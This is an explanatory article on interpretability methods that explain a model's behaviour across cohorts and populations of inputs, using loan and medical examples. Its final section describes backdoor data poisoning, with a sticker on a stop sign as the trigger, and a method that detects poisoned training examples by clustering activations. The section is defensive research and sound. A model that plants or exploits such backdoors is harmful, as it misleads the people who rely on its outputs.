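# Explaining a model's behaviour across cohorts and populations of inputs

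## Explaining one input, a cohort of inputs, or the whole model

Interpretability is the study of why machine-learning models produce the outputs they do. Most interpretability methods look for what led a model to its output on a single input, such as one photograph or one question to a chatbot. Fewer methods explain many inputs together. A population is the full set of inputs that a model receives or could receive in some setting, such as a month of traffic to a chat assistant. A cohort is a group of inputs that a researcher explains together because they share some property or an algorithm found them to be similar.

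*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model that decides loan applications from age, income and debt-to-income ratio (the share of income that goes on debt payments). Suppose the model approves anyone who earns at least $50,000 and has a debt-to-income ratio of 30% or less, and refuses everyone else, so age makes no difference.

### One applicant, some applicants, all applicants

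A local explanation accounts for one output on one input. For example, a model refuses an applicant who earns $20,000 and has a debt ratio of 10%, and she wants to know why. The reason is her income. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for financial regulators, suggests that a counterfactual may serve a layperson best. A counterfactual is a change that would have reversed the decision, which in this case is earning another $30,000 a year. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) notes that a developer investigating one strange failure may also want a local explanation.

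A global explanation is a single account meant to describe the model's behaviour on all inputs. For the loan model, it is the full rule with both thresholds. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect developers, validators and regulators to care more about global explanations than customers do.

Cohort explanations lie between explanations of one input and explanations of the whole model. For applicants who earn $50,000 or more, the debt ratio determines every decision, while the model refuses everyone who earns less, whatever their debt ratio. Each statement covers many applicants, but neither holds for the whole population.

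An average over everyone can hide this sort of pattern completely. *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a synthetic medical example in which a model predicts a disease from a patient's age and the fraction of relatives who have it. A feature counts as important if a small change to it would flip the prediction. Over all patients, age looks more important than family history. But when the patients are split into three cohorts, both features matter for young patients with a heavy family history, only age matters for young and middle-aged patients with a light one, and neither matters for older patients.

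Researchers use these terms differently. *ReasonX* (2026) defines a group explanation as covering similar inputs that also get the same prediction, which would exclude the cohort of high earners above, since the model approves some and refuses others. *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare* (2020) points out that a cohort explanation could count as a global explanation of the subgroup or as a collection of local explanations. Both readings work under the formal definitions in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026), where an explanation is a simple model that closely approximates the original on some region of inputs. The region is every input on which people intend to use the model for a global explanation, and a small ball around a single input for a local one. Because only the size of the region differs, there is a continuum between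 the two. Meng and colleagues treat the number of cohorts as setting the position on this continuum, from one cohort, which gives a global explanation, to as many cohorts as inputs, which gives local ones.

Koriche and Bounia also put a number on how well a short list of features, $K$, explains the whole model $f$. Draw an applicant $x$ at random. Then draw a second applicant $z$ at random from those who match $x$ on every feature in $K$. The global relevance of $K$ is the probability that the model gives both the same decision:

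$$\Pr\big(f(x) = f(z)\big), \quad \text{where } z_K = x_K.$$

Suppose that half of all applicants earn $50,000 or more and that, independently, half have a debt ratio of 30% or less. If $K$ contains only income, its relevance is 0.75, because two low earners always get the same decision, while two high earners get the same decision half the time. Income and debt ratio together score 1. Age alone scores 0.625, which is how often two random applicants get the same decision. The local version of the measure holds $x$ fixed. For the applicant who earns $20,000, income alone scores 1, so it fully explains her decision even though it only partly explains the model's decisions across all applicants.

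### The working vocabulary

An **activation** is the vector of numbers that a layer of a neural network computes for an input. Suppose the loan model is a small neural network with two internal units. The income unit outputs how far an applicant's income falls below $50,000, in tens of thousands of dollars, and the debt unit outputs how far the debt ratio exceeds 30%, in tens of percentage points. Each unit outputs zero if its limit isn't crossed, and the network approves the applicant when both outputs are zero. The applicant with an income of $20,000 and a 10% debt ratio has the activation (3, 0), and someone with the same income and a 50% ratio has (3, 2). A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a much longer vector for every token.

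An **embedding** is a vector that represents a whole text or image, so that similar items lie close together. "How do I appeal a loan refusal?" might become (0.9, 0.1) and "The bank turned down my mortgage" (0.8, 0.2), while a request for a soup recipe might become (0.1, 0.9). Real embeddings have far more dimensions, and nobody can tell what a given dimension means just by looking at it.

**Feature attribution.** A feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to one output. The simplest method replaces a feature with a typical value and checks how the output changes. Suppose the typical applicant earns $60,000 and has a debt ratio of 20%. The model approves the refused applicant, who earns $20,000, if her income is changed to the typical value, but still refuses her if only her debt ratio is changed. The method therefore attributes the refusal entirely to income.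 It fails for someone with a $20,000 income and a 50% debt ratio, because changing either feature alone doesn't change the output, so both score zero. Shapley values, which the popular method SHAP estimates, avoid this problem by starting from the typical applicant, adding the real features in every possible order and averaging the effect of each. Income and debt ratio then each get half the attribution. LIME, the other standard method, makes many small changes to the input and fits a simple linear model to the results.

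An input's Shapley scores can depend on how the model treats other kinds of input. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) studies this in models that apply different formulas to different inputs. For example, a bank might judge salaried applicants on income and self-employed applicants on business assets. A salaried applicant can still get a nonzero score for business assets, because the calculation averages over cases in which her employment type is treated as unknown. Amoukou and Brunel propose scoring regions of similar inputs instead, which makes theirs a cohort method.

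**Clustering** sorts items into groups by similarity, without predefined labels. The best-known algorithm, k-means, needs the number of groups beforehand. For example, six applicants might have these incomes, in tens of thousands of dollars, and debt ratios, in tens of percent: A (2, 5), B (2, 4), C (3, 5), D (7, 1), E (8, 1) and F (7, 2). To find two groups, k-means starts with two centres, here A and B, a deliberately poor choice. It assigns each applicant to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats both steps until nobody changes group.

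| Round | Centre 1 | Centre 2 | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 5) | (2, 4) | A, C | B, D, E, F |
| 2 | (2.5, 5) | (6, 2) | A, B, C | D, E, F |
| 3 | (2.3, 4.7) | (7.3, 1.3) | A, B, C | D, E, F |

B starts in the wrong group and moves in the second round. The third round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops. The choice of units matters a good deal, because if income were measured in single dollars, differences in income would far outweigh differences in debt.

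A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a second network that learns to represent a model's activations using a few active entries from a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is called a latent, and many latents respond to something a person can name. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) give the example of latent 42, which is active on text about dogs. They label a latent by showing a language model ten phrases that activate it and ten that do not, then asking what the activating phrases have in common.

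A **circuit** is a subset of a model's components and connections that is meant to account for a behaviour. In the loan network, the debt unit and its connections form a circuit for high earners, because deleting the income unit changes no decision in that cohort. The same circuit fails on low earners, so a circuit also has a scope. Researchers have mostly looked for circuits behind a general capability, but *Query Circuits* (2025) traces how a language model answers one prompt. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, circuits with 1.3% of the model's connections recovered about 60% of its performance on average.

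### Describing the inputs, the outputs, or the computation

People use "explaining a population" for at least three different achievements, and it is easy to do one and claim another.

The two groups of applicants from the k-means example describe inputs, namely who applies to the bank. The groups would be the same if the bank replaced its model, which is a good sign that they carry no information about the model.

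A refusal rate describes outputs. In the half-and-half population above, the model refuses 75% of applicants, and 50% of those who earn $50,000 or more. A new model would change those figures only if it made different decisions. Jiang and colleagues did something similar for chat assistants when they compared answers to the same prompts and found that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often than nine other leading models. This finding describes Grok-4's behaviour but doesn't identify what inside Grok-4 produces it. They used a sparse autoencoder, but they ran it on the activations of a separate "reader" model as it read the answers, and they say explicitly that they are interpreting data. Using a sparse autoencoder therefore doesn't determine whether an explanation is about a model's outputs or its internals.

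An explanation in terms of the income unit and the debt unit describes how the network computes its outputs from its inputs. A different network could make identical decisions by other means, and this explanation would then be wrong even though every refusal rate stayed correct. Evidence about computation is therefore harder to get than evidence about behaviour. SHAP and LIME measure how sensitive the output is to the input, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out, and do not reveal the internal steps. Finding a piece of information in the activations is not enough either, because a network could carry an applicant's age through every layer and never use it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) maps which internal parts influence which others, but calls its explanations incomplete because nobody could compute the model's output from such a map without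 going back to the model.

Confusing a description of usage with an explanation of the model does the most damage with chat assistants. *Clio* (2024) presents an Anthropic system, also called Clio, that clusters conversations with Claude to find patterns in how people use it. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio's privacy protections, focuses on clusters based on what each user asked for. Suppose one such cluster, labelled "help with a loan application", holds 4% of conversations. Its operator learns that people ask the assistant about loans, but not whether the advice was good or why the assistant gave it. A topic cluster describes usage and does not by itself explain the model. Clusters based on summaries of the assistant's replies would describe its outputs, which is a step closer to explaining the model. The distinction between usage and outputs is slightly less clear in long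 conversations, because what a user types next depends on what the assistant just wrote.

### Two meanings of attribution over a dataset

"Attribution" causes similar confusion. It can mean scoring the input features for every item in a dataset and averaging the scores, which might show the bank that income mattered most across last year's applications. The term is also used for tracing a behaviour back to the training data. The bank might find, for example, that the model learned to refuse low earners from a few hundred loans that defaulted in one bad year.

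In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) explain why feature attribution and data attribution look so alike. Both remove something and observe how the output changes, or approximate that change. Feature attribution removes part of an input and leaves the trained model unchanged. Data attribution removes a training example, and the most direct version retrains the model without it and compares the results. Doing this for each of a million examples would take a million retrainings, so practical methods estimate the result. Zhang and colleagues see the shared techniques as a reason to study these methods together, along with attribution to internal components. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) excludes training-data attribution because it addresses a different question. These positions are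 compatible. The arithmetic is similar, but an average over inputs scores a feature such as income, while data attribution scores a training example such as a loan somebody took out years ago. A bank that wanted to change the model's behaviour would need data attribution to know which records to fix.

### A cluster as an explanation

Clusters of inputs alone do not explain a model, but *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a simple way to turn them into a crude explanation. A researcher divides the inputs or activations into clusters, runs the model on a representative of each cluster, such as its centre, and treats the result as the model's behaviour on everything in that cluster. This approximates the model by a piecewise constant function, with one fixed output per region and a jump at each border.

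For the loan model, the final cluster centres are an applicant earning about $23,000 with a debt ratio of 47%, whom the model refuses, and one earning about $73,000 with a ratio of 13%, whom it approves. The resulting explanation, "refuse group 1, approve group 2", is right about all six applicants. Ayonrinde and Jaburi credit it with being testable against the model's actual decisions and with letting users trade simplicity for accuracy by changing the number of clusters.

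The explanation first loses variation within a cluster. An applicant with an income of $70,000 and a debt ratio of 40% is nearer to the second centre, so the explanation predicts approval, but the model rejects the application. More clusters would fix this case, but with enough of them every applicant would be a cluster of one and the explanation would just be a list of decisions.

Clustering also leaves out the mechanism, and adding more clusters helps less with this problem. A model that ignored debt and approved everyone above $50,000 would produce the same two-cluster explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a valid mechanistic explanation to lay out a chain of causes inside the network, which clustering does not do. They add that clustering may predict new cases poorly if outliers disturb the procedure. k-means assigns every input to the nearest cluster, so even a very unusual input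 gets that cluster's explanation. With text, the average of a thousand embeddings is not a sentence that anyone can give to the model, so somebody has to choose a real conversation to represent the cluster.

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, claims that any explanation simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs. That is too strong for a model with redundant parts, because the loan rule leaves out age and loses nothing. The claim does hold for the two-cluster summary, and Li proves a useful bound on how such an explanation does when the population changes. Suppose an explanation's error is within $\varepsilon_0$ of the model's on today's population, but exceeds it by at least $\delta$ on average in some region. If a share $\lambda$ of the population shifts into that region, the explanation's overall error exceeds the model's by at least $\lambda\delta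 - \varepsilon_0$. Say the two-cluster explanation is wrong about every high earner with heavy debts, a group that makes up 2% of this year's applicants, and right about everyone else. If a fifth of applications shift to that group in another year, the bound gives an error rate of at least 18%. The exact rate is about 22% if the rest of the mix stays the same, even though the model's rule has not changed.

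## Averaging feature importance over a dataset or a cohort

A simple way to explain a population is to score the features on every input separately and then average the scores. The scores usually come from SHAP. For a model $f$ with $d$ features, the Shapley value that it estimates for feature $i$ on an input $x$ is

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v_x(S\cup\{i\}) - v_x(S)\big].$$

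$D$ is the full set of features. $v_x(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and the others take values from randomly drawn inputs. The bracket is therefore the change in that average when feature $i$ also keeps its value from $x$.

In the earlier loan example, the model outputs 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and its average output over the half-and-half population is 0.25. For an applicant within both limits, income and debt ratio each score 0.375, which together account for the rise from 0.25 to 1. For a high earner with heavy debts, income scores 0.125 and debt ratio scores −0.375.

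Averaging these scores directly is no use. When features are independent, every feature's scores average exactly zero, because they measure departures from the population's own average. The usual global summary is the mean absolute value instead:

$$\bar\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_x\,|\phi_i(x)|.$$

Income and debt ratio each get an importance of 0.25, and age gets 0. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers who use interpretability tools, and all ten relied on this kind of ranking somewhere in their work.

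### Influence on the output and contribution to accuracy

Mean absolute SHAP measures how far a feature moves the output, whether or not the movement is correct. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed SAGE, which divides up the model's accuracy. It applies the Shapley formula to

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big],$$

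where $Y$ is the correct answer, $\ell$ is the loss, $f_S$ is the model's average output given only the features in $S$, and $f_\varnothing$ is its average output given none of them. The SAGE values of all features add up to the total reduction in loss compared with always predicting the average.

Suppose a feature raises the prediction by 2 on half the inputs and lowers it by 2 on the other half, independently of everything else. Its mean absolute SHAP value is 2. If the true outcome moves by the same amounts, removing the feature would raise the model's squared error by 4, so its SAGE value is +4. If the outcome is unrelated to the feature, removing it would lower the squared error by 4, so its SAGE value is −4. Computing SAGE values requires the correct answer for every input.

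SAGE is still an average, so its positive and negative parts can cancel. If the shifts of 2 are right for half the population and baseless for the other half, the feature's SAGE value is 0.

Covert and colleagues tested SAGE by retraining models on thousands of feature subsets and checking whether each subset's total score predicted the new model's loss. The correlation was 0.99 on bank-marketing data and 0.49 on handwritten digits. But the much simpler method of shuffling one feature at a time and measuring the lost accuracy gave correlations within about 0.003 of SAGE's on all five datasets. SAGE looks more useful for debugging. When they shifted the month column of the bank data by one, the month's SAGE value dropped sharply.

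Neither summary reliably shows whether a model uses a feature. SHAP mixes values from different inputs, so it often runs the model on combinations that never occur in the data. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) use this to build a function on ring-shaped data whose first feature scores exactly zero everywhere on the ring, even though the output depends on that feature. They recommend shuffling every column of the data independently before computing and averaging the scores, and prove that a feature with zero scores over all such combinations is safe to drop.

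According to *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025), SAGE can make the opposite mistake and assign importance to a feature the model doesn't use if that feature correlates with one it does. In the loan model, SAGE could assign importance to age simply because older applicants earn more. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore warns against using a global Shapley score to choose which features to keep.

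### What one number per feature hides

A feature that contributes +2 on half the inputs and −2 on the other half has a mean contribution of 0 and a mean absolute contribution of 2. The mean absolute contribution shows that the feature matters, but only splitting the inputs into two cohorts, with means of +2 and −2, shows that it raises the output for one and lowers it for the other. A second feature that contributes 5 on one input in 1,000 and nothing on the rest has a mean absolute contribution of 0.005. It would rank near the bottom by that measure, although it outweighs the first feature on that one input.

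| Summary of the scores | Feature at +2 or −2 | Feature at 5 on one input in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.005 |
| Mean absolute value | 2 | 0.005 |
| Range | 4 | 5 |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 4 | 0 |
| Share of inputs where it scores highest in size | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Okeson and colleagues compared similar summaries on real data, but counted how often a feature was among an input's top three. In a model that predicts from census records whether someone earns over $50,000, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because of a few extreme values. Capital gain had a higher mean absolute score than weekly working hours (0.73 against 0.43), but was in the top three for fewer people (20% against 34%).

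They then showed seven of the developers the standard ranking, followed by all four rankings. Five of the seven looked for places where the rankings disagreed. One noticed a group of patients with diastolic blood pressure below 20, which was almost certainly a data error. Participants also became less sure that they understood the model, as the researchers had hoped. Several worried about the extra time. Everyone saw the standard ranking first, so some of the change may have come from looking at the same model for longer. The study did not measure whether the developers' understanding became more accurate.

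A better summary statistic still doesn't identify the two cohorts, and finding them can be difficult. *Interpreting Inflammation Prediction Model via Tag-based Cohort Explanation* (Meng, Larke and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that weights potassium intake positively for patients with a low body-mass index (BMI) and negatively for those with a high one. Suppose half of each group eats a lot of potassium, and the model outputs +4 or −4 depending on the combination of intake and BMI. Potassium then scores +2 or −2 for each patient. Splitting by BMI alone leaves the mean score at 0 in both cohorts, because each contains people on both diets. Among patients with a high intake, however, the same split gives +2 for low BMI and −2 for high BMI.

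Amoukou and Brunel discuss almost the same case, a model that outputs one feature multiplied by the sign of another. Their importance scores are squared, so the two regimes look identical. They propose adding signed scores to separate the regimes. Adding them isn't enough if the first feature is spread evenly around zero, because a value of 0.5 in one regime gives the same signed scores as −0.5 in the other. The clustering then needs the feature's value too.

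*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) calls this loss of information aggregation bias and attributes it to interactions between features. Its method, GADGET, divides the inputs into regions with as little interaction as possible within each. In bike-rental data, for instance, the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day. Averaging causes a similar problem when researchers score a model's internal components over a dataset to find a circuit.

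### Learning the cohorts and their explanations together

Users who already know which groups matter can average feature importance within each one. SHAP's software lets them define cohorts by hand or ask for a given number of cohorts. Users who don't know the groups can cluster the inputs and then explain each cluster, though this may group inputs that the model treats differently. They can also explain every input and then cluster the explanations (whole attribution maps, for images), but the inputs in a cluster may then have nothing recognisable in common.

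In 2021, Gao, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning Groupwise Explanations for Black-Box Models*, proposed a method called GIME that learns both parts at once. It explains a model with $K$ linear formulas, where $K$ is the number of explanations a user is willing to read, and a region in which each formula applies. The objective is

$$\min_{\Theta,\Psi}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_k(x_i)\sum_{x'\in \mathcal{N}(x_i)} L\big(f(x'),\theta_k^{\top}x'\big) + \lambda_1\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Omega(\theta_k)+\lambda_2\,\Omega(\Psi).$$

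Here $\theta_k$ holds the weights of formula $k$, $\mathcal{N}(x_i)$ is a set of slightly altered copies of input $x_i$, and $L$ is the formula's error on those copies. The probability $p_k(x_i)$ that formula $k$ applies to $x_i$ depends on the region parameters $\Psi$. The last two terms penalise complicated formulas and complicated regions.

The algorithm starts from k-means clusters and fits a linear formula to each. It then alternates between adjusting the regions with the formulas fixed and refitting the formulas with the regions fixed.

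Gao and colleagues require a region to involve few features, so that people can understand it, and to be expressive enough to separate inputs that need different explanations. Membership in a region must also depend only on the input, because otherwise a user would have to see the model's output before knowing which explanation predicts it. They define each region by a direction in feature space, and an input most likely belongs to the region whose direction is closest to its own.

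GIME was tested on six datasets, explaining the language model BERT on three text tasks and a support vector regression model on three tables of numbers. On unseen movie reviews, its formulas matched BERT's label 77.4% of the time, against 73.9% for the best baseline. The margins on the other two text tasks were 0.9 and 3.1 percentage points. On the tables, GIME's error was 15% to 19% below the best baseline's. These results favour learning regions and explanations together, but the formulas are still a rough summary of BERT, since they disagree with it on about a fifth of two-way classifications.

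Gao and colleagues also asked five people to predict the model's output on five unseen inputs per dataset. With GIME, participants got 84% right on movie reviews and 92% on car fuel economy, compared with 76% and 80% for the best alternatives. Each percentage is based on 25 answers, so GIME led by two answers on movie reviews and three on fuel economy.

### Recomputing the scores inside each cohort

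An average of ordinary SHAP scores within a cohort still reflects the model's behaviour outside it, as the salaried applicant's score for business assets did. CohEx, the method of Meng and colleagues, recomputes the scores using only the cohort's members as reference data. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in X_j}\big\|\omega(X_j,x)-e_j\big\|^2+\lambda\sqrt{\max\!\Big(\frac{k-k^*}{|X|},\,0\Big)},$$

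where $X$ is the dataset, $\omega(X_j,x)$ is the vector of feature scores for $x$ with cohort $X_j$ as the reference, $e_j$ is the cohort's average, and $k^*$ is the number of cohorts the user wants. The first term is small when members have similar scores, and the second charges for extra cohorts.

The algorithm picks random inputs as centres, assigns every input to the nearest one, recomputes all the scores within each cohort, and then adds or removes centres to reduce the objective. Because changing the cohorts changes the scores, it repeats the last two steps until the result stops improving. It isn't guaranteed to converge, so Meng and colleagues run it from several random starts and keep the best result.

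One proposal is that a cohort explanation should fit the cohort's members, use few cohorts, and divide the inputs into regions that don't overlap. It should also be local, meaning that two models that behave identically inside a cohort get the same explanation there. Finally, it should be stable, so that repeated runs find the same cohorts and adding one random input to a cohort barely changes its average feature importance.

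CohEx met some of these requirements much better than others. The results below use four cohorts and SHAP scores for a model that predicts hourly bike rentals. VINE clusters inputs by their explanations alone, REPID splits them with a decision tree, and the one-pass version is CohEx without the recomputation.

| Method | Spread of scores within cohorts (lower is better) | Locality error (lower is better) | Agreement between runs |
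|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 0.66 | 3.60 | 80% |
| REPID | 1.16 | 2.53 | 100% |
| One-pass version | 0.48 | 3.19 | 39% |
| CohEx | 0.32 | 0.50 | 44% |

The low agreement between runs is a serious weakness for tracking cohorts over time, since a cohort might change only because the random start was different. CohEx also did worse on spread in the synthetic patient task when Meng and colleagues used SHAP, scoring 0.009 against almost zero for VINE and REPID. Some of its advantage elsewhere may come from scale, because SHAP scores tend to shrink when the reference inputs resemble the input being explained, and the squared distances between scores shrink too.

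Recomputing the scores within a cohort also changes what they measure. With all applicants as the reference, the loan model's high earners have mean absolute scores of 0.25 for income and 0.375 for debt ratio. With only high earners as the reference, income gets 0 and debt ratio gets 0.5, which shows more clearly what separates approvals from refusals in that cohort. But the model refuses all low earners, so every feature scores 0 when they are the reference for their own cohort, even though their income is the reason they were refused. Explaining a low earner's refusal therefore requires the wider reference group.

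*GRANITE* (2026) also restricts the reference data to a region, with the aim of reducing disagreement between different attribution methods.

### Cohorts that a domain expert can read

A centre in a space of 37 features is hard to interpret. TagHort, a method by Meng, Larke and colleagues, instead describes each cohort with tags such as "female" or "has smoked", and every member must match all of the cohort's tags. The algorithm first maximises the smallest number of tags that any cohort has. Among the groupings that reach this maximum, it picks the one in which members of the same cohort have the most similar feature scores.

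The researchers applied it to a model that predicts high or low inflammation from diet and personal characteristics, using US health-survey data on 19,460 adults. The model was right 76.4% of the time and relied mostly on BMI. To stop BMI from dominating the clusters, they grouped people only by the scores of the 17 food features and used personal characteristics for the tags.

When there were four cohorts, each cohort had at least two tags. In both cohorts of people who had smoked, the model attributed less of a reduction in inflammation than average to carrots, tomatoes and dried fruit, and treated sugary drinks as more harmful than average. It treated alcohol as most harmful among women who had never smoked. The researchers connect the smoking results to published findings on vitamin C, and say the alcohol result might reflect a hidden confounder or a bias in the model. A nutrition scientist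 can dispute claims stated this way. But agreement with the literature is weak support, because the researchers looked for matching studies after seeing the cohorts.

The drawback of TagHort's readable descriptions is that tags are necessary for membership but not sufficient, so some women who never smoked are in other cohorts, and a new patient might match several descriptions. TagHort therefore fails Gao and colleagues' test that a user should be able to work out which explanation applies to an unseen case. REPID predicted people's feature scores more accurately for every number of cohorts, but its cohorts were very uneven. At its most accurate setting, more than half of its 16 cohorts had fewer than 40 people.

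### Few cohorts or many

Using more cohorts generally gives a closer fit to the inputs used to form them, but beyond some point it stops improving the fit to unseen inputs. On newsgroup posts, GIME's accuracy rose with the number of explanations up to about 15 and then slowly fell. TagHort uses four cohorts because its error on held-out people stopped improving beyond that number.

The number of clusters matters less if inputs are grouped by the model's behaviour. Amoukou and Brunel group inputs by how much the prediction error grows when each feature is missing. On a simple synthetic model with two regimes, their method identified 96% to 98% of the features that mattered for an input, whether it used 2 clusters or 20. Shapley values for single inputs identified 41%, and LIME identified 53%. Clustering the raw inputs instead lowered their method's figure to 89%. On a model with more complicated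 interactions, k-means identified at most 64% with any number of clusters they tried.

Adding cohorts is also an inefficient way to catch rare effects. For 1,000 inputs with the two features from the earlier example, if the scores stay fixed, splitting the inputs into the +2 and −2 groups lowers the first term of the CohEx objective by 4. A third cohort for the single input where the other feature contributes 5 lowers it by only about 0.025. If the user asked for two cohorts and $\lambda$ is 1, the third adds a penalty of $\sqrt{1/1000}$, or about 0.032, so creating it would raise the objective overall.

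### One counterfactual for a whole group

A cohort explanation can also be a recommendation instead of a set of scores. Suppose a bank refuses three applicants with low debts who earn $20,000, $35,000 and $45,000. Separate counterfactuals might show that they would have been approved with incomes of $52,000, $60,000 and $71,000. A group counterfactual gives all three the same target, $50,000, which makes the bank's rule much easier to spot.

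Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, got the idea for group explanations from dairy farmers who were trying out a model that predicts disease in cows. The farmers often saw the same prediction for several similar animals and wanted one explanation for all of them. The algorithm generates a counterfactual for each of five similar cases and finds which features change most often. It then takes values for those features from real cases with the opposite prediction, substitutes them into all five, and keeps the values that reverse the most predictions. The resulting explanation covers only those five cases, whereas the method in *Optimal Transport Group Counterfactual Explanations* learns a mapping that can also produce counterfactuals for new members of the group.

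Warren and colleagues tested whether counterfactual explanations help people predict a model's decisions. Their 207 participants guessed whether an income model would place someone above or below $50,000, first on 40 cases with explanations and then on 40 without. In the second phase, participants who had seen individual counterfactuals were right 81.6% of the time, compared with 83.9% for those who had seen group counterfactuals and 83.2% for those who had seen group counterfactuals with a hint that the person belonged to a group of similar people.

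The differences between the three conditions were not statistically significant (p = 0.84). But Warren and colleagues report "modest but definite improvements", based on a separate test for a rising trend across the conditions (p = 0.013). That claim is too generous, because they predicted that the hint group would come first and it came second. A harder task might still reveal a benefit, since participants were already right about 80% of the time in the first phase.

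## Clustering inputs by the model's activations, explanations and errors

GIME and CohEx adjust cohorts and explanations together, while an older approach works in separate steps. A researcher chooses a vector to represent each input, usually reduces it to fewer dimensions, and runs a clustering algorithm. The researcher then looks through each cluster, guesses what its members share, and tests the guess on the model. The choice of vector matters most, because it determines which inputs count as similar.

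Four loan applicants show how much it matters. Their activations below come from the small loan network, and the scores are Shapley values that use the half-and-half population as the reference.

| Applicant | Income | Debt ratio | Activation | Scores for income and debt | Decision | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | $48,000 | 20% | (0.2, 0) | (−0.375, 0.125) | Refuse | Approve |
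| X | $52,000 | 20% | (0, 0) | (0.375, 0.375) | Approve | Approve |
| Y | $90,000 | 5% | (0, 0) | (0.375, 0.375) | Approve | Refuse |
| Z | $90,000 | 50% | (0, 2) | (0.125, −0.375) | Refuse | Refuse |

K-means with two groups, applied to the applicants' income and debt ratio in the same units as before, puts W with X and Y with Z. This grouping doesn't use the model, but the other three do. Grouping by activation puts W, X and Y together, because W misses the income limit by only $2,000. Grouping by score separates the two refusals from the two approvals, and a third group would separate the refusal over income from the refusal over debt. Grouping by error puts W with Y, the two applicants the model gets wrong.

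### Activations: finding poisoned training data

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model. For example, an attacker might add photographs of stop signs with a small sticker to the training data of a road-sign classifier and label them as speed limits. The trained model still recognises ordinary stop signs, but classifies any stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit. Ordinary tests miss this because the testers don't know to include signs with the sticker.

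Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed a way to find the poisoned examples. A real speed limit and a stop sign with a sticker get the same label for different reasons, and they expected the difference to appear in the network's activations. Their method has five steps:

1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
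2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Separate the examples by label and reduce each label's activations to ten dimensions, using independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions.
4. Split each label into two clusters with k-means.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

They tested it on handwritten digits with 10%, 15% or 33% of a class poisoned, on road signs with 15% or 33% (the backdoor didn't work at 10% or less), and on film reviews with 10%. Clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean digits with 99.97% accuracy at 10% poison and made no mistakes on the signs or reviews. Clustering the raw pixels of the digits instead gave 58.6% accuracy at 10% poison, which is worse than calling every image clean. It reached 90.8% at 33% poison, so part of the separation was already present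 in the images.

The fifth step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison. Chen and colleagues compared three ways to decide. The simplest is to look at the size of the smaller cluster, since k-means tends to cut a clean class roughly in half. They also used the silhouette score, a common test of cluster quality. For one example it is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

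where $a$ is the average distance to the other members of its cluster and $b$ is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. In the earlier k-means example, applicant A has $a = 1$ and $b \approx 6.5$, so the score is about 0.85. Averaging over all examples gives the score of the whole clustering.

The most expensive test is to remove a cluster, retrain the network and classify the removed examples. A network that never saw the stickers should call those images stop signs. The test divides the number of removed examples that get their original label by the number that get the most common other label, and treats a ratio below 1 as a sign of poison. The results for ten classes were:

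| Test | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| Ratio after retraining | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 315.5 |

Only retraining left a wide margin. The silhouette scores overlap, and even the highest is low, although k-means separated the poisoned data almost perfectly in these experiments. So a low silhouette score is only weak evidence that a cluster is meaningless.

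The method assumes that poisoned examples form a visible group. Chen and colleagues argue that they should because a poisoned stop sign still looks like a stop sign, which the network has to distinguish from speed limit signs. Ordinary variation within a class should matter less, since the network never had to learn it. To check this, they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, and the method's accuracy was still 99.9%.

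But k-means isolates the poison only if the poison is also common or very distinctive. Suppose the clean activations follow a bell curve along their widest direction. For isolating the poison to reduce the k-means error more than cutting the clean data in half does, the poison must be more than about 2.7 standard deviations away if it makes up 10% of the class, or more than about 8 if it makes up 1%.

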